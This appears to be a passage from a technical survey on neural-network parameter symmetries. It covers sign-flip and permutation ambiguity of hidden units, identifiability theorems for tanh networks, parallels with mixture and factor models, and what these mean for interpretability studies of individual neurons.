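Wiese and colleagues tested these predictions on a network with one input, three tanh units and one output. It has ten parameters, and each typical parameter vector has 2³ × 3! = 48 equivalent versions. They fitted it to two artificial data sets, one of 150 points along a noisy sine curve and one of 400 points. In the sine-curve experiment, the sampled parameters of the three units had the same distribution, with several peaks.

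They then removed the symmetries with an algorithm that resembles relabelling methods for mixtures but handles signs first. It treats each unit in each draw as a point whose coordinates are the unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights.

1. Find a plane through the origin that stays as far as possible from all the points, so that it cuts through few clusters.
2. Flip the signs of every unit on one side of the plane. All the points are now on the other side.
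3. Label each point with its unit's current number. For each unit in a draw, look at the labels of the 1,024 nearest points to estimate which number suits it best.
4. Renumber the units in the draw accordingly, starting with the clearest case and never giving two units the same number.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, 256 times in these experiments, so that the numbering becomes consistent across draws.

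A network with several hidden layers goes through these steps one layer at a time, starting with the last.

Choosing the plane from the draws avoids a problem with simpler rules, such as requiring every incoming weight to be positive. Suppose a unit has parameters (b, c, a) = (0.1, 1, 2) in one draw and (−0.1, 1, 2) in the next. These are almost the same unit, but the rule would turn the second into (0.1, −1, −2), far from the first. Ordering the means of the galaxy mixture failed for a similar reason.

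On the sine-curve data, the sign flips left three clusters of points, and the renumbering assigned one cluster to each unit. Each unit then had its own single-peaked distribution, and the whole posterior had only one mode, so the apparent variety of solutions had come entirely from the symmetries.

On the other data set, three modes remained. They correspond to visibly different curves through the data, which Wiese and colleagues attribute to the network's limited capacity. This is genuine multimodality, like the two explanations of the galaxy velocities, and "unit 1" need not have the same role in all three modes. The experiments are small, and the authors describe the algorithm as a proof of concept, but the results show that units can be as indistinguishable in practice as they are in theory, and that "unit 1" could be described only after someone had chosen a numbering and a sign.

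### Harmless for prediction

Wiese and colleagues nevertheless call the symmetries "a benign phenomenon". They are concerned with prediction, and equivalent parameter vectors give identical predictions. A sampler therefore needs to cover only one version of each solution. The draws can come from different versions, as long as the analyst averages the predictions and not the weights.

The number of chains needed depends on how many different functions the posterior supports. Wiese and colleagues assumed three, with probabilities of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08 that an independent chain would find them, and calculated that 1,274 chains would find all three with a probability of at least 99%. Their calculation does not use the number of symmetric copies. In the network with 2.58 × 10^54 equivalent versions, the predictions had settled by the time one draw had been taken from each of 1,274 chains. In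 16 of the 18 combinations of nine data sets and two network sizes, this method predicted new data at least as well as both one long chain and an ensemble of ten trained networks.

Papamarkou and colleagues are more concerned about the symmetries, which they say waste computing time and trap samplers in one mode. But they too found that a chain could predict accurately without converging in weight space. So, as with mixtures, good predictions are not evidence that statements about a numbered unit are meaningful.

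### Sign switching in factor analysis

Factor analysis, which explains many measured variables by a few unobserved factors, resembles a tanh layer more closely than a mixture model does. *A Comparison of Bayesian Inference Techniques for Sparse Factor Analysis* (Foo and Shim, 2021) writes the model as Y = LF + E, where Y contains the data, F the values of the factors, L the loadings (how strongly each factor affects each variable) and E random errors. Renumbering the factors leaves the product LF unchanged, as does reversing the signs of a factor and its loadings together. Foo and Shim count up to 2^K × K! equivalent modes for K factors, the same formula as for a tanh layer. Loadings correspond to outgoing weights and factors to activations, although a network computes its activations from the input, whereas an analyst has to infer the factors.

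The ordinary factor model has even more freedom, because rotations that blend several factors also leave the fit unchanged. Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras (2020), in *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models*, conclude that posterior means and credible intervals for the loadings are meaningless without a correction, while predictions are unaffected. Their remedy first rotates each draw so that, as far as possible, each variable depends on one factor, then looks for the signed permutation that best aligns the draw with a common reference. *Tree-Embedded Bayesian Factor Models for Multidimensional Categorical Distributions* (2026) applies this method but recommends treating the aligned factors as an interpretable summary of the results.

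Independent component analysis is closer still to a tanh layer. It separates mixed signals, such as several voices recorded by several microphones, into independent sources. If at most one source is normally distributed, the analyst can no longer rotate the sources, and once their scale is fixed, only their order and signs remain arbitrary. In an irreducible one-layer tanh network, the curved activation function rules out rotations in a similar way.

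In *A Parameterization-Invariant DIC*, Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh (2026) measured how often chains disagree on sign by simulating 1,200 data sets with six variables and one factor, and running four chains on each from random starting points. The chains did not all settle on the same sign in 1,065 cases, or 89%. This is close to the 87.5% (1 − 2/16) expected if a fair coin toss decided each chain's sign.

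In the case Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh plot, one chain settled on negative loadings and the other three on positive ones, and none switched afterwards. Pooling the four chains would cut the average loadings roughly in half. This can badly distort the results of methods that rely on such averages. The deviance information criterion, a score for comparing models, estimates a model's effective number of parameters partly from the fit at the posterior means. The model had 18 free parameters, but the average estimate was −1,307. A version that doesn't use the posterior means gave 19.0.

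Statisticians in this field also recognize when a symmetry needs no correction. In *Clustering Multivariate Data using Factor Analytic Bayesian Mixtures*, Papastamoulis (2019) gives every mixture component its own factor model, so both labels and signs can switch. He relabels the components but does not correct the signs, because the quantities he needs do not depend on them.

### Other kinds of hidden units

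Renumbering works for any layer whose units all use the same activation function. Other symmetries depend on that function. According to *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024), a unit has a scaling symmetry if there are numbers p and q for which σ(pz) = qσ(z) at every z, where σ is the activation function. For tanh, p = q = −1 gives the sign flip. For the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, p = q can be any positive number.

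The table lists the exact symmetries that five kinds of unit have in addition to renumbering. The entries for tanh, ReLU and linear units follow the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025).

| Unit | Activation | Change that preserves the output | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | tanh(z) | Flip the signs of the incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights | The sign of the activation |
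| Logistic | 1/(1 + e^−z) | Make the same flip and add the old outgoing weights to the next layer's biases | Whether the activation is high or low on a given input |
| ReLU | max(0, z) | Multiply the incoming weights and bias by any c > 0 and divide the outgoing weights by c | The size of the activation |
| Gated linear | φ(gate) × value | Multiply the value weights (and any value bias) by any c ≠ 0 and divide the outgoing weights by c | The size and sign of the activation |
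| Linear | z | Apply any invertible matrix to the layer's incoming weights and biases, and its inverse to the outgoing weights | Which combination of inputs the unit computes |

The logistic function σ satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so aσ(z) = a − aσ(−z). The signs of a logistic unit's weights can therefore be flipped without changing the network's output if the next bias absorbs the extra a. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, describe such functions as a constant plus an odd function (one that changes sign with its input). Because the flip also shifts a bias, the usual normal prior is not quite invariant under it, and the posterior means of the weights need not be exactly zero. A single ReLU unit has no such sign flip. ReLU units still have identical marginal posteriors, but their weights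 can have non-zero means.

The function a network computes does not fix the size of a ReLU unit's activation, but training might. Many training methods penalise the sum of the squared weights, and Laurent and colleagues prove that one choice of scales minimises this penalty. The small networks they trained with such a penalty never reached that minimum, so a unit's scale remained partly an accident of training. According to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), the only invertible matrices that can be moved from one side of a ReLU layer to the other are permutations combined with positive scalings, which do not blend units. In a linear layer, any invertible matrix can be moved across, so the individual units cannot be identified from the function.

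Gated linear units matter most for current language models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Each unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs, the gate and the value, then applies a function φ to the gate and multiplies the result by the value. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that multiplying a unit's value weights by a factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the output exactly unchanged. The factor can be negative. So if a neuron fires when its activation is positive, some network equivalent to Llama-3.1-8B has a neuron L2:5664 that fires on exactly the inputs that make its activation negative in the released model.

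Importance scores can be just as arbitrary. Multiplying a unit's value weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but it divides the gradient with respect to the value weights by 10 and multiplies the gradient with respect to the outgoing weights by 10. This follows from the analysis in *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026). Ranking units by the size of either gradient can therefore produce different rankings for the same function.

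Some interpretability researchers already take this into account. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) classify neurons in 12 language models by the angles between their weight vectors. The cosine between the value weights and the outgoing weights keeps its sign when both vectors flip, so they use it to distinguish neurons that strengthen the direction they read from neurons that weaken it. The cosine between the gate weights and the outgoing weights changes sign under the same flip, so they use only its absolute value. Their finding that strengthening is more common in early-middle layers and weakening in later ones therefore does not depend on the numbering or signs of the neurons.

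### Training runs instead of posterior draws

Interpretability researchers usually study the units of one trained network, and the warning doesn't apply there because the units' numbering and signs stay the same throughout. A researcher may therefore object that the warning is irrelevant, since nobody in the field interprets posterior averages, but the problem returns as soon as someone combines results from several training runs.

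Foo and Shim describe the same situation in factor analysis. Their sampler rarely switched labels or signs within a chain, and each chain usually explored only one of the equivalent modes. They did not consider this a serious problem, but chains with different starting values could end up in different modes, so they had to relabel the draws before combining the chains. A training run is like one of these chains. Its labels are stable, but another run would probably have produced different ones.

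Under ordinary gradient descent, networks trained from different random seeds have the same symmetry as posterior draws. Let E be a signed permutation and θ the starting weights. The training loss is the same at Eθ as at θ, and E only reorders numbers and flips signs, so the gradient at Eθ is E times the gradient at θ. Each training step therefore preserves the relation between the two networks, and if training takes θ to θ*, it takes Eθ to Eθ*. The usual random starting weights are as likely to be Eθ as θ, so the trained weights are as likely to be Eθ* as θ*. As a result, the average of any weight attached to a hidden tanh unit tends to zero across seeds.

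A toy experiment by Laurent and colleagues shows the effect of renumbering hidden units. They repeatedly trained networks with two hidden ReLU units on the same simple task and plotted the outgoing weights of 10,000 trained networks. The main cluster of solutions appeared twice, as mirror images with the two units exchanged.

The two-unit tanh example shows how ignoring the symmetry causes errors. Suppose one seed produces row 1 of the earlier table and another produces row 8. The two networks compute the same function, but unit 1 is tanh(3x + 1) in the first and tanh(−x + 2) in the second. Comparing them unit by unit would suggest that they had learned different things. Averaging their weights gives a network that computes 3 tanh(x + 1.5). At x = 5 it outputs about 3.00, while both originals output 1.00. If the seeds had produced rows 1 and 4, all the weights would have cancelled in the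 average.

Counting how often a numbered unit has some property is no better. Suppose that in every run of a network with 128 tanh units, exactly one unit is strongly positive on X and no other unit responds to X. By symmetry, this will be unit 7 in only one run out of 128 on average. If the sign flip makes the responding unit strongly negative on X in half the runs, unit 7 will be strongly positive in only one run out of 256 on average. Someone who followed only unit 7 across seeds would conclude that detectors of X are rare, although every network has a unit that responds to X.

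Comparing whole layers can avoid the problem. A common summary of a layer is a table of the similarities between its responses to pairs of inputs. Theiss and colleagues write this table as a sum with one term per unit, so the order of the units does not matter. Flipping a tanh unit's sign doesn't matter either, because each term multiplies two activations of the same unit. Rescaling ReLU units does change the table, even though the network's function stays the same. The table also doesn't describe individual units, so a researcher who wants to know whether a particular detector appears in every run must first match the units across runs.

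## The view that a trained network's units are identified well enough

Units never switch labels within a single stored network, so label switching may be only a mild concern for most interpretability studies. There is still the question of whether a different network with the same function would have different units. Mathematicians have answered this almost completely for tanh networks. Apart from redundant units, the function determines everything about the hidden units except their order and signs.

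### Reading the units off the function

Sussmann's 1992 theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer, f(x) = d + Σᵢ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ). It states that irreducible networks with the same function differ only by a signed permutation of their hidden units. The theorem does not assume that the networks have the same number of hidden units. A network is irreducible if every aᵢ and bᵢ is non-zero and no two units share the same pair (bᵢ, cᵢ), up to sign. With several inputs, bᵢ is a list of weights that are not all zero. These conditions exclude units that have no effect, units whose activation is constant, and pairs of units that one unit could replace.

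As Fefferman and Markel note in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (1993), Francesca Albertini and Eduardo Sontag also proved a sharp uniqueness theorem for one hidden layer, using complex numbers. Complex numbers make it possible to see where the function stores the information about each unit. For complex z, tanh(z) becomes infinite at iπ/2 and at every point a whole multiple of iπ away from it. These points are its poles. Near a pole p, the function behaves like r/(z − p), where the number r is the residue, and for tanh every residue is 1. The unit a tanh(bx + c) has a pole wherever bx + c equals a pole of tanh, which happens at

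x = −c/b + iπ(m + ½)/b, for m = 0, ±1, ±2, …

These points lie on a vertical line in the complex plane. Their spacing, π/|b|, gives the size of b. Their horizontal position, −c/b, then gives c, and the residue at each point, a/b, gives a. Reversing the signs of a, b and c together changes none of these three quantities, so the poles determine the unit only up to its sign.

For the earlier example, f(x) = 2 tanh(3x + 1) − tanh(x − 2), the poles are as follows.

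| | 2 tanh(3x + 1) | −tanh(x − 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | −1/3 | 2 |
| Spacing | π/3 ≈ 1.05 | π ≈ 3.14 |
| Height of the lowest pole above the real line | π/6 ≈ 0.52 | π/2 ≈ 1.57 |
| Residue | 2/3 | −1 |

One can work out from the left-hand column of numbers alone that b is 3 or −3. If b = 3, then c = 1 and a = 2, and if b = −3, then c = −1 and a = −2. The limits of f at the two ends of the real line are 1 and −1, and the output bias d is their average, 0.

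Units with the same value of −c/b have their poles on the same vertical line, where they can cancel. In tanh(x) − 3 tanh(3x), for example, every pole of the first unit is also a pole of the second. The residues there add up to 1 − 3 × ⅓ = 0, so the first unit's poles all cancel. In *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020) use the unit with the largest |b| to show that some pole always survives. This unit's lowest pole, at height π/(2|b|), is closer to the real line than any other unit's pole on the same vertical line, so nothing can cancel it. In the example, this pole is at iπ/6. Its residue of −1 identifies the unit −3 tanh(3x), and subtracting that unit leaves tanh(x), whose poles no longer cancel.

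Repeating this step removes the units on each line in decreasing order of |b|. The step could fail only if two units on a line had the same |b|. Irreducibility rules this out, because two such units would have the same incoming weight and bias up to sign.

### The same reasoning for mixtures

Functions are linearly independent if a weighted sum of them is zero everywhere only when all the weights are zero. Vlačić and Bölcskei restate a lemma of Sussmann's that the only basic linear relations among the functions tanh(bx + c) and the constant function are tanh(z) − tanh(z) = 0 and tanh(z) + tanh(−z) = 0. Distinct units are therefore linearly independent if we choose the signs so that every b is positive. Uniqueness follows because subtracting two networks with the same function but different units would give a weighted sum that is zero everywhere even though some of its weights are not zero.

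The same rule holds for mixtures. In 1968, Sidney Yakowitz and John Spragins proved that the finite mixtures of a family are identifiable up to relabelling exactly when the distributions in the family are linearly independent. One half of the proof is the subtraction argument above. For the other half, suppose some sum of distinct component densities with nonzero weights is zero everywhere. Each density integrates to 1, so the weights add up to 0. Moving the negative terms to the other side and rescaling gives two mixtures with different components and the same density.

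Henry Teicher's 1963 result that normal mixtures are identifiable can also be proved by peeling off one component at a time. Suppose a weighted sum of different normal densities is zero everywhere. As x increases, the ratio of the density with the largest variance to each of the others grows without limit. If several share that variance, the same is true of the one with the largest mean. The others cannot cancel it, so its weight must be zero. One can then remove it and repeat the argument with the rest.

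For networks with one input, the link to mixtures is more than an analogy. The logistic distribution is a bell-shaped distribution with slightly heavier tails than the normal. If its location is m and its scale is s, the probability of a value of at most x is

F(x) = ½ + ½ tanh((x − m)/(2s)).

A tanh unit with positive b is therefore a shifted and stretched version of this function, with location −c/b and scale 1/(2b). The example network is f(x) = 4F₁(x) − 2F₂(x) − 1, where F₁ has location −1/3 and scale 1/6, and F₂ has location 2 and scale 1/2. So a one-input tanh network is, up to a constant, a mixture of logistic distributions whose weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. The identifiability of ordinary logistic mixtures is a special case of Sussmann's theorem.

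Some families of distributions fail the test. Let U(p, q) be the uniform distribution between p and q. Then

½ U(0, 2) + ½ U(1, 3) = ¾ U(0, 3) + ¼ U(1, 2).

Both sides have density ¼ between 0 and 1, ½ between 1 and 2, and ¼ between 2 and 3. Relabelling cannot turn one pair of components into the other, and no amount of data could show whether the population contains a group that ranges from 0 to 3.

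Hidden units can fail in exactly the same way. The clipped ReLU, ρ, outputs 0 for negative inputs, 1 for inputs above 1, and the input itself in between. Vlačić and Bölcskei point out that

ρ(t) = ½ ρ(2t) + ½ ρ(2t − 1),

so one can keep splitting a unit into two without ever changing the function. Since ρ(t) is also the probability that a value drawn from U(0, 1) is at most t, this identity simply expresses U(0, 1) as an equal mixture of U(0, ½) and U(½, 1). Whether "unit 1" has a definite meaning up to order and sign therefore depends on the activation function, just as the meaning of "component 1" depends on the family of distributions.

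### Deeper networks

Fefferman and Markel extended the uniqueness theorem to tanh networks with any number of layers. They assume that

- every weight is non-zero,
- every bias is non-zero, and no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value, and
- when a unit feeds into two units of the next layer, the ratio of the two weights is not a fraction p/q with q between 1 and 100D², where D is the number of units in that next layer.

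If two such networks give the same output for every input, they have the same number of layers, the same number of units in each layer and the same weights, up to signed permutations of the units within each hidden layer.

The proof again uses poles. With one input t, a first-layer unit has its poles on a vertical line, as before. Near one of them, t₀, its activation behaves like r/(t − t₀). A second-layer unit applies tanh to a sum that contains this activation. As t approaches t₀, the sum grows without limit and equals a pole of tanh at infinitely many points, so the second-layer unit has infinitely many poles crowded around t₀. In terms of 1/(t − t₀), these poles are almost evenly spaced, and the spacing gives the weight between the two units, up to sign.

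Each further layer adds poles that accumulate around those of the layer before. We can therefore work back from the output to the first layer by finding the points where poles accumulate, then the points where those points accumulate, and so on. The number of steps gives the depth of the network. As in the one-layer case, poles of different units sometimes cancel, which makes the full proof considerably longer than this sketch.

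The networks that violate these conditions fill no volume in parameter space, but they include many that people would want to use. A missing connection is a zero weight, and many designs omit biases. Rounding can also violate the third condition. If all the weights in a layer are whole multiples of one step size, from −127 to 127 steps, the ratio of any two is a fraction with a denominator of at most 127.

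Vlačić and Bölcskei removed most of these restrictions in 2020, settling a problem that Fefferman had left open. Their theorem for tanh allows missing connections, zero biases and connections that skip layers. It requires only that every hidden unit has a path to the output, that no two units with the same sources have the same incoming weights and bias up to sign, and that each unit feeding the output directly has a non-zero output weight. Any two networks that meet these conditions and compute the same function differ only by a renumbering of units and sign flips. The theorem does not assume beforehand that the two networks have the same architecture.

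Their proof reduces the problem to whether a network that meets the conditions and has at least one hidden unit can output zero for every input. A tanh network cannot, because it always has a pole somewhere. But for ReLU, the absolute value and the clipped ReLU, they construct networks that meet the conditions and output zero for every input. Two networks with one of these activation functions can therefore compute the same function even though no sequence of the one-layer symmetries (such as reordering and rescaling units) connects them.

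The case for well-identified units is limited because the theorem for deep networks covers tanh and a family of similar activation functions, but not ReLU. It also does not cover language models such as Llama-3.1-8B, which have gated units and attention layers with an entirely different structure.

### Why single units and not other directions

Even if the network's function determines its units, a researcher might ask why units deserve more attention than other directions in a layer, such as the sum or difference of two activations. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues offer a possible reason in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. They look for invertible matrices A that satisfy σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for some matrix B and every x, where σ is the activation function. These are the changes of coordinates that the next layer can undo exactly.

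For ReLU, A can only reorder units and rescale them by positive factors. Godfrey and colleagues prove a similar result for every activation function that is neither constant nor linear and is differentiable except at finitely many points. For these functions, A can reorder units and rescale them individually, but it cannot mix them. If A mixed two units, the slope of the left-hand side with respect to one unit's input would vary with the other unit's input, which cannot happen on the right-hand side.

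For tanh, the factors p and q must satisfy tanh(pz) = q tanh(z) for every z. Letting z become large shows that q is 1 or −1, and comparing the slopes at zero shows that p = q, so only sign flips are possible.

For ReLU, the argument goes one step further. The symmetries always map a unit's axis to a unit's axis, but they map any other direction to infinitely many directions. For example, rescaling the second unit can turn (1, 1) into (1, t) for any positive t. So, up to sign, the units' axes are the only directions that can belong to a finite set that all the symmetries preserve. This step does not carry over to tanh. Signed permutations of two tanh units turn (1, 1) only into (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the symmetries preserve this finite set of diagonals too. In tanh networks, the better reason to single out the units is the uniqueness theorem, which implies that no equivalent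 irreducible network of the same kind has a blend of two units as one of its units.

Godfrey and colleagues call it speculation that these symmetries justify the focus on single units. The argument has a gap, because the symmetries determine which changes of coordinates the architecture allows but not where training puts recognisable concepts. The next layer takes weighted sums of the activations, so it can use a concept spread over ten units as easily as one that occupies a single unit.

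Their most relevant experiment uses network dissection, which measures how well individual units match concepts from a fixed list. They applied increasingly large random rotations to the activations of three image classifiers, so that each new coordinate blended many units, and counted how many coordinates matched a concept. The count fell as the rotation grew in a standard ResNet-50, which applies ReLU to the layer in question. It did not fall in a ResNet-50 trained without that ReLU, and it rose in a ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function at that point.

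This fits the symmetry argument, since without an activation function nothing in the architecture distinguishes the original coordinates from the rotated ones. But the comparison covers only three networks, and the two without the ReLU had far fewer coordinates that matched a concept to begin with. A list of concepts chosen in advance may also miss what the rotated coordinates represent.

Two other experiments test the symmetries themselves, on small convolutional networks that classify images. Here a "unit" is a channel, which applies the same weights at every position in the image. In one experiment, Godfrey and colleagues transformed the weights of a layer, froze everything up to that layer and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. Accuracy fell much less after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation, as the theory predicts.

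In the other experiment, they connected the early layers of one network to the later layers of another that had started from a different random seed. The original networks were about 91% accurate. When the connecting layer could only reorder and rescale channels, accuracy dropped by less than 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers tested. A connecting layer that could blend channels freely nearly restored the original accuracy. Much of the difference between training runs therefore looks like relabelling and rescaling, but some of it does not.

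### Circuits made of single neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a large language model. It tests whether explanations in terms of neurons need to be larger than explanations in terms of features from sparse autoencoders. These are separately trained networks that re-express a model's activations using a larger set of features, few of which are active at a time. Researchers often use them because many believe that concepts are spread over too many neurons for neurons to be good building blocks for explanations.

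Their main test is subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For instance, the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". For each of four sentence patterns, they use 300 pairs of sentences to score the neurons and 40 other pairs to test the result. They score a neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences by an estimate of how strongly that activation affects the relative probability of the two verbs. The highest-scoring neurons form the circuit.

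To test a circuit, they replace the activations of all other neurons with their averages and check whether the model still prefers the correct verb. They also replace the activations inside the circuit and check whether the preference disappears. With their best scoring method, about 200 neurons, counted separately at each word position, were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly. The circuit is a tiny part of the model, which has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, and is about as small as the circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

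Earlier studies often treated the coordinates of a feed-forward block's output as its "neurons". These coordinates are weighted sums of the hidden activations, and no activation function is applied to each one separately. With a standard scoring method, circuits in these coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than circuits of hidden neurons. Arora and colleagues suspect that this is because the activation function gives the hidden coordinates a special status, which is close to Godfrey and colleagues' reasoning about symmetry.

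In a second study, they asked the instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, with names such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, multiplying the group's activations by a suitable factor changed the model's top answer in the way the group's name suggested. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

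Rescaling the activation of just one neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions of this kind. Neuron L2:5664, from the earlier "a/an" study, had almost no effect when researchers removed it alone, so causal claims about single neurons have to be checked case by case.

Arora and colleagues do not discuss equivalent networks, but the symmetries of gated units do not affect their measurements. If we multiply a neuron's value weights by c and divide its outgoing weights by c, the change in its activation becomes c times as large, but a given change in activation has 1/c times the effect on the output, so the score stays the same. Replacing an activation with its average, or multiplying it by a fixed factor, also has the same effect on the output in both versions. The statement that some neuron of this model can switch its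 answers from capitals to states is therefore true of every version that differs only by such rescalings, sign flips and renumbering. Rankings by the size of the weight gradients, discussed in the previous section, can change under these rescalings.

The results are good evidence that neurons are useful units of explanation in this model, but they do not show that the function determines the neurons. The study examines a single set of weights for each model, and the uniqueness theorems do not apply to the models' gated units. A small circuit that works may not be the only one, and the comparison with sparse autoencoders suggests that a different set of components can do equally well. Building the Texas circuit also involved manual choices, including removing 12 neurons from all the circuits beforehand. Arora and colleagues consider a reasonably complete circuit still too large for a person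 to interpret easily.

### Exact functions and finite data

The theorems assume that someone knows the function exactly. For a one-input tanh network, knowing it on a short interval would be enough in principle, because two such networks that agree on an interval agree everywhere. But a finite list of inputs is not enough. The two-unit network has seven parameters, so five exact observations would typically leave a two-dimensional family of networks that fit them all. Vlačić and Bölcskei accordingly describe their result as a limit on how much non-uniqueness is unavoidable. Agreement on a training sample alone can only leave more networks that fit.

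Noise makes things worse, even with many observations. Compare the one-unit networks

10 tanh(0.1x) and 20 tanh(0.05x).

The two candidates have clearly different units, and for very large x their outputs approach 10 and 20. But for inputs between −1 and 1, both outputs are close to x and differ by at most 0.0025. If the inputs were spread evenly over this range and each measured output had a random error with standard deviation 0.1, it would take about 45,000 observations to separate the candidates by two standard errors. Far fewer observations would determine the product of the incoming and outgoing weights, which is 1 in both cases, but they would constrain each weight only weakly.

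The reason is that the poles are far from any observed input. The first unit's lowest pole is about 15.7 above the real line, and the second's is about 31.4 above it. Recovering poles from measurements on the real line means extrapolating into the complex plane, where small errors can grow enormously.

Vlačić and Bölcskei give an even starker example in an earlier paper, *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* (2019). For any ε > 0, they construct an activation function σ that stays within ε of the clipped ReLU but for which a uniqueness theorem holds at every network depth. The theorem requires only that every unit has inputs and outputs and that no two units in a layer have the same incoming weights and bias. With the clipped ReLU itself, one unit can be split into two without changing the function the network computes. With σ in its place, the single unit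 σ(t) and the pair ½σ(2t) + ½σ(2t − 1) are different functions, as the theorem implies, but they differ by at most 2ε at any input, so for small ε they are impossible to tell apart in practice.

Mixture models have the same weakness. A mixture of two normal distributions is identifiable up to relabelling, but the plant heights that Jasra and colleagues analysed were not enough to separate the two types of plant reliably.

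These difficulties matter less than they might seem to for a stored network, because a researcher who has the weights does not need to infer the units from noisy outputs and can compute the function for any input to within rounding error. The theorems guarantee that any other irreducible tanh network with exactly the same function has the same units, up to order and sign. They do not guarantee this for networks that only fit the same training data, or that give nearly the same answers on the inputs people care about. A researcher can therefore have good grounds for claiming that one network has a unit that detects X, but still be guessing that any network that performs the task as well has one.

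## The view that redundant units are the real problem

In an irreducible tanh network, relabelling does little to undermine claims about single units. The unit whose activation changes sign at −1/3 exists in all eight versions of the two-unit example, and removing it has the same effect on the output each time. But if a network has more units than its function needs, the same output can be split among them in infinitely many ways, and the effect of removing one unit depends on the split.

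On this view, the harm comes from redundancy rather than relabelling. The clearest precedent is in statistics, where Rousseau and Mengersen, in *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models*, call the non-identifiability of a mixture with surplus components "much stronger" than the kind caused by permuting labels.

### Four kinds of redundancy

*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) gives the full equivalence class of any tanh network with one hidden layer, including the reducible networks that the uniqueness theorems leave out. A tanh network with one hidden layer is reducible if it meets any of four conditions.

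| Condition | What the function fixes | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| aᵢ = 0 | Nothing about unit i's input side | bᵢ and cᵢ |
| bᵢ = 0 | d + aᵢ tanh(cᵢ) | How this constant divides between the unit and the output bias |
| (bᵢ, cᵢ) = (bⱼ, cⱼ) | aᵢ + aⱼ | How the sum divides between the two units |
| (bᵢ, cᵢ) = (−bⱼ, −cⱼ) | aᵢ − aⱼ | Either outgoing weight, as long as the other changes with it |

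The first three conditions can occur in almost any feed-forward network. The last one needs an activation function with a sign-flip symmetry like that of tanh.

Identical units cause the most trouble for claims about removal. Suppose a network computes tanh(x) with two hidden units that both have incoming weight 1 and bias 0. Its function is a₁ tanh(x) + a₂ tanh(x), so the outgoing weights a₁ and a₂ only have to add up to 1. The table shows the output at x = 1 for three choices of these weights.

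| (a₁, a₂) | Intact network | Without unit 1 | Without unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.762 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| (1, 0) | 0.762 | 0 | 0.762 |
| (5, −4) | 0.762 | −3.046 | 3.808 |

Removing unit 2 halves the output in the first network, does nothing in the second and multiplies it by five in the third. A researcher would conclude that unit 2 promotes the output in the first network, is irrelevant to it in the second and suppresses it in the third. Each conclusion is correct for its own network, but none is a fact about tanh(x), the function all three networks compute. Renumbering the units can't remove the disagreement, because neither unit in the first network behaves like either unit in the third.

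Cancellation can even produce units that correspond to nothing in the function. The network

tanh(x) + 7 tanh(5x − 2) − 7 tanh(5x − 2)

also computes tanh(x). It has two units whose activations change sign at x = 0.4, and removing either one changes the output by almost 7 at most inputs. Both would look like important detectors of whether x exceeds 0.4, although the function does nothing special there.

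Claims about whole groups of units are more reliable than claims about individual units. In every network that computes tanh(x), removing all the units whose activation is tanh(x) or −tanh(x) leaves a constant output. This follows from Farrugia-Roberts's description of the equivalence class, in which the outgoing weights of such a group always have the same total after correcting for signs.

### Reducing a network to a standard form

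Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm that turns any one-layer tanh network into a canonical form, first removing any redundancy. Earlier algorithms only corrected signs and sorted the units, so they could return different forms for two equivalent reducible networks.

1. Look for a unit that meets one of the four conditions, and blank it by setting its incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight to zero. If its activation was constant, add its contribution to the output bias. If it duplicated another unit, add its outgoing weight to the other unit's, or subtract it if the two had opposite signs. Repeat until no remaining unit meets a condition.
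2. Flip the sign of every remaining unit that has a negative incoming weight.
3. Sort the units by decreasing incoming weight, using the bias to break ties. The blank units come last.

For example, take a network with output bias −2 tanh(1), or about −1.523, and these five units, written as (b, c, a) as before.

| Unit | Parameters | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 5) | Keeps it, but reduces its outgoing weight to 5 − 3 = 2 |
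| 2 | (−3, −1, 3) | Merges it into unit 1 |
| 3 | (−1, 2, 1) | Flips it to (1, −2, −1) |
| 4 | (0, 1, 2) | Adds 2 tanh(1) to the output bias, which becomes 0 |
| 5 | (7, 4, 0) | Blanks it |

The result is (3, 1, 2), (1, −2, −1) and three blank units. This is the example 2 tanh(3x + 1) − tanh(x − 2), in the order of the first row of its table.

No step of the algorithm changes the function, and the units that remain after the first stage form an irreducible network. If two networks compute the same function, their remaining units can differ only by a signed permutation, which the flipping and sorting remove. So two networks compute the same function exactly when the algorithm returns the same result for both. Farrugia-Roberts calls the number of remaining units the rank, which is the smallest number of hidden units that can compute the function.

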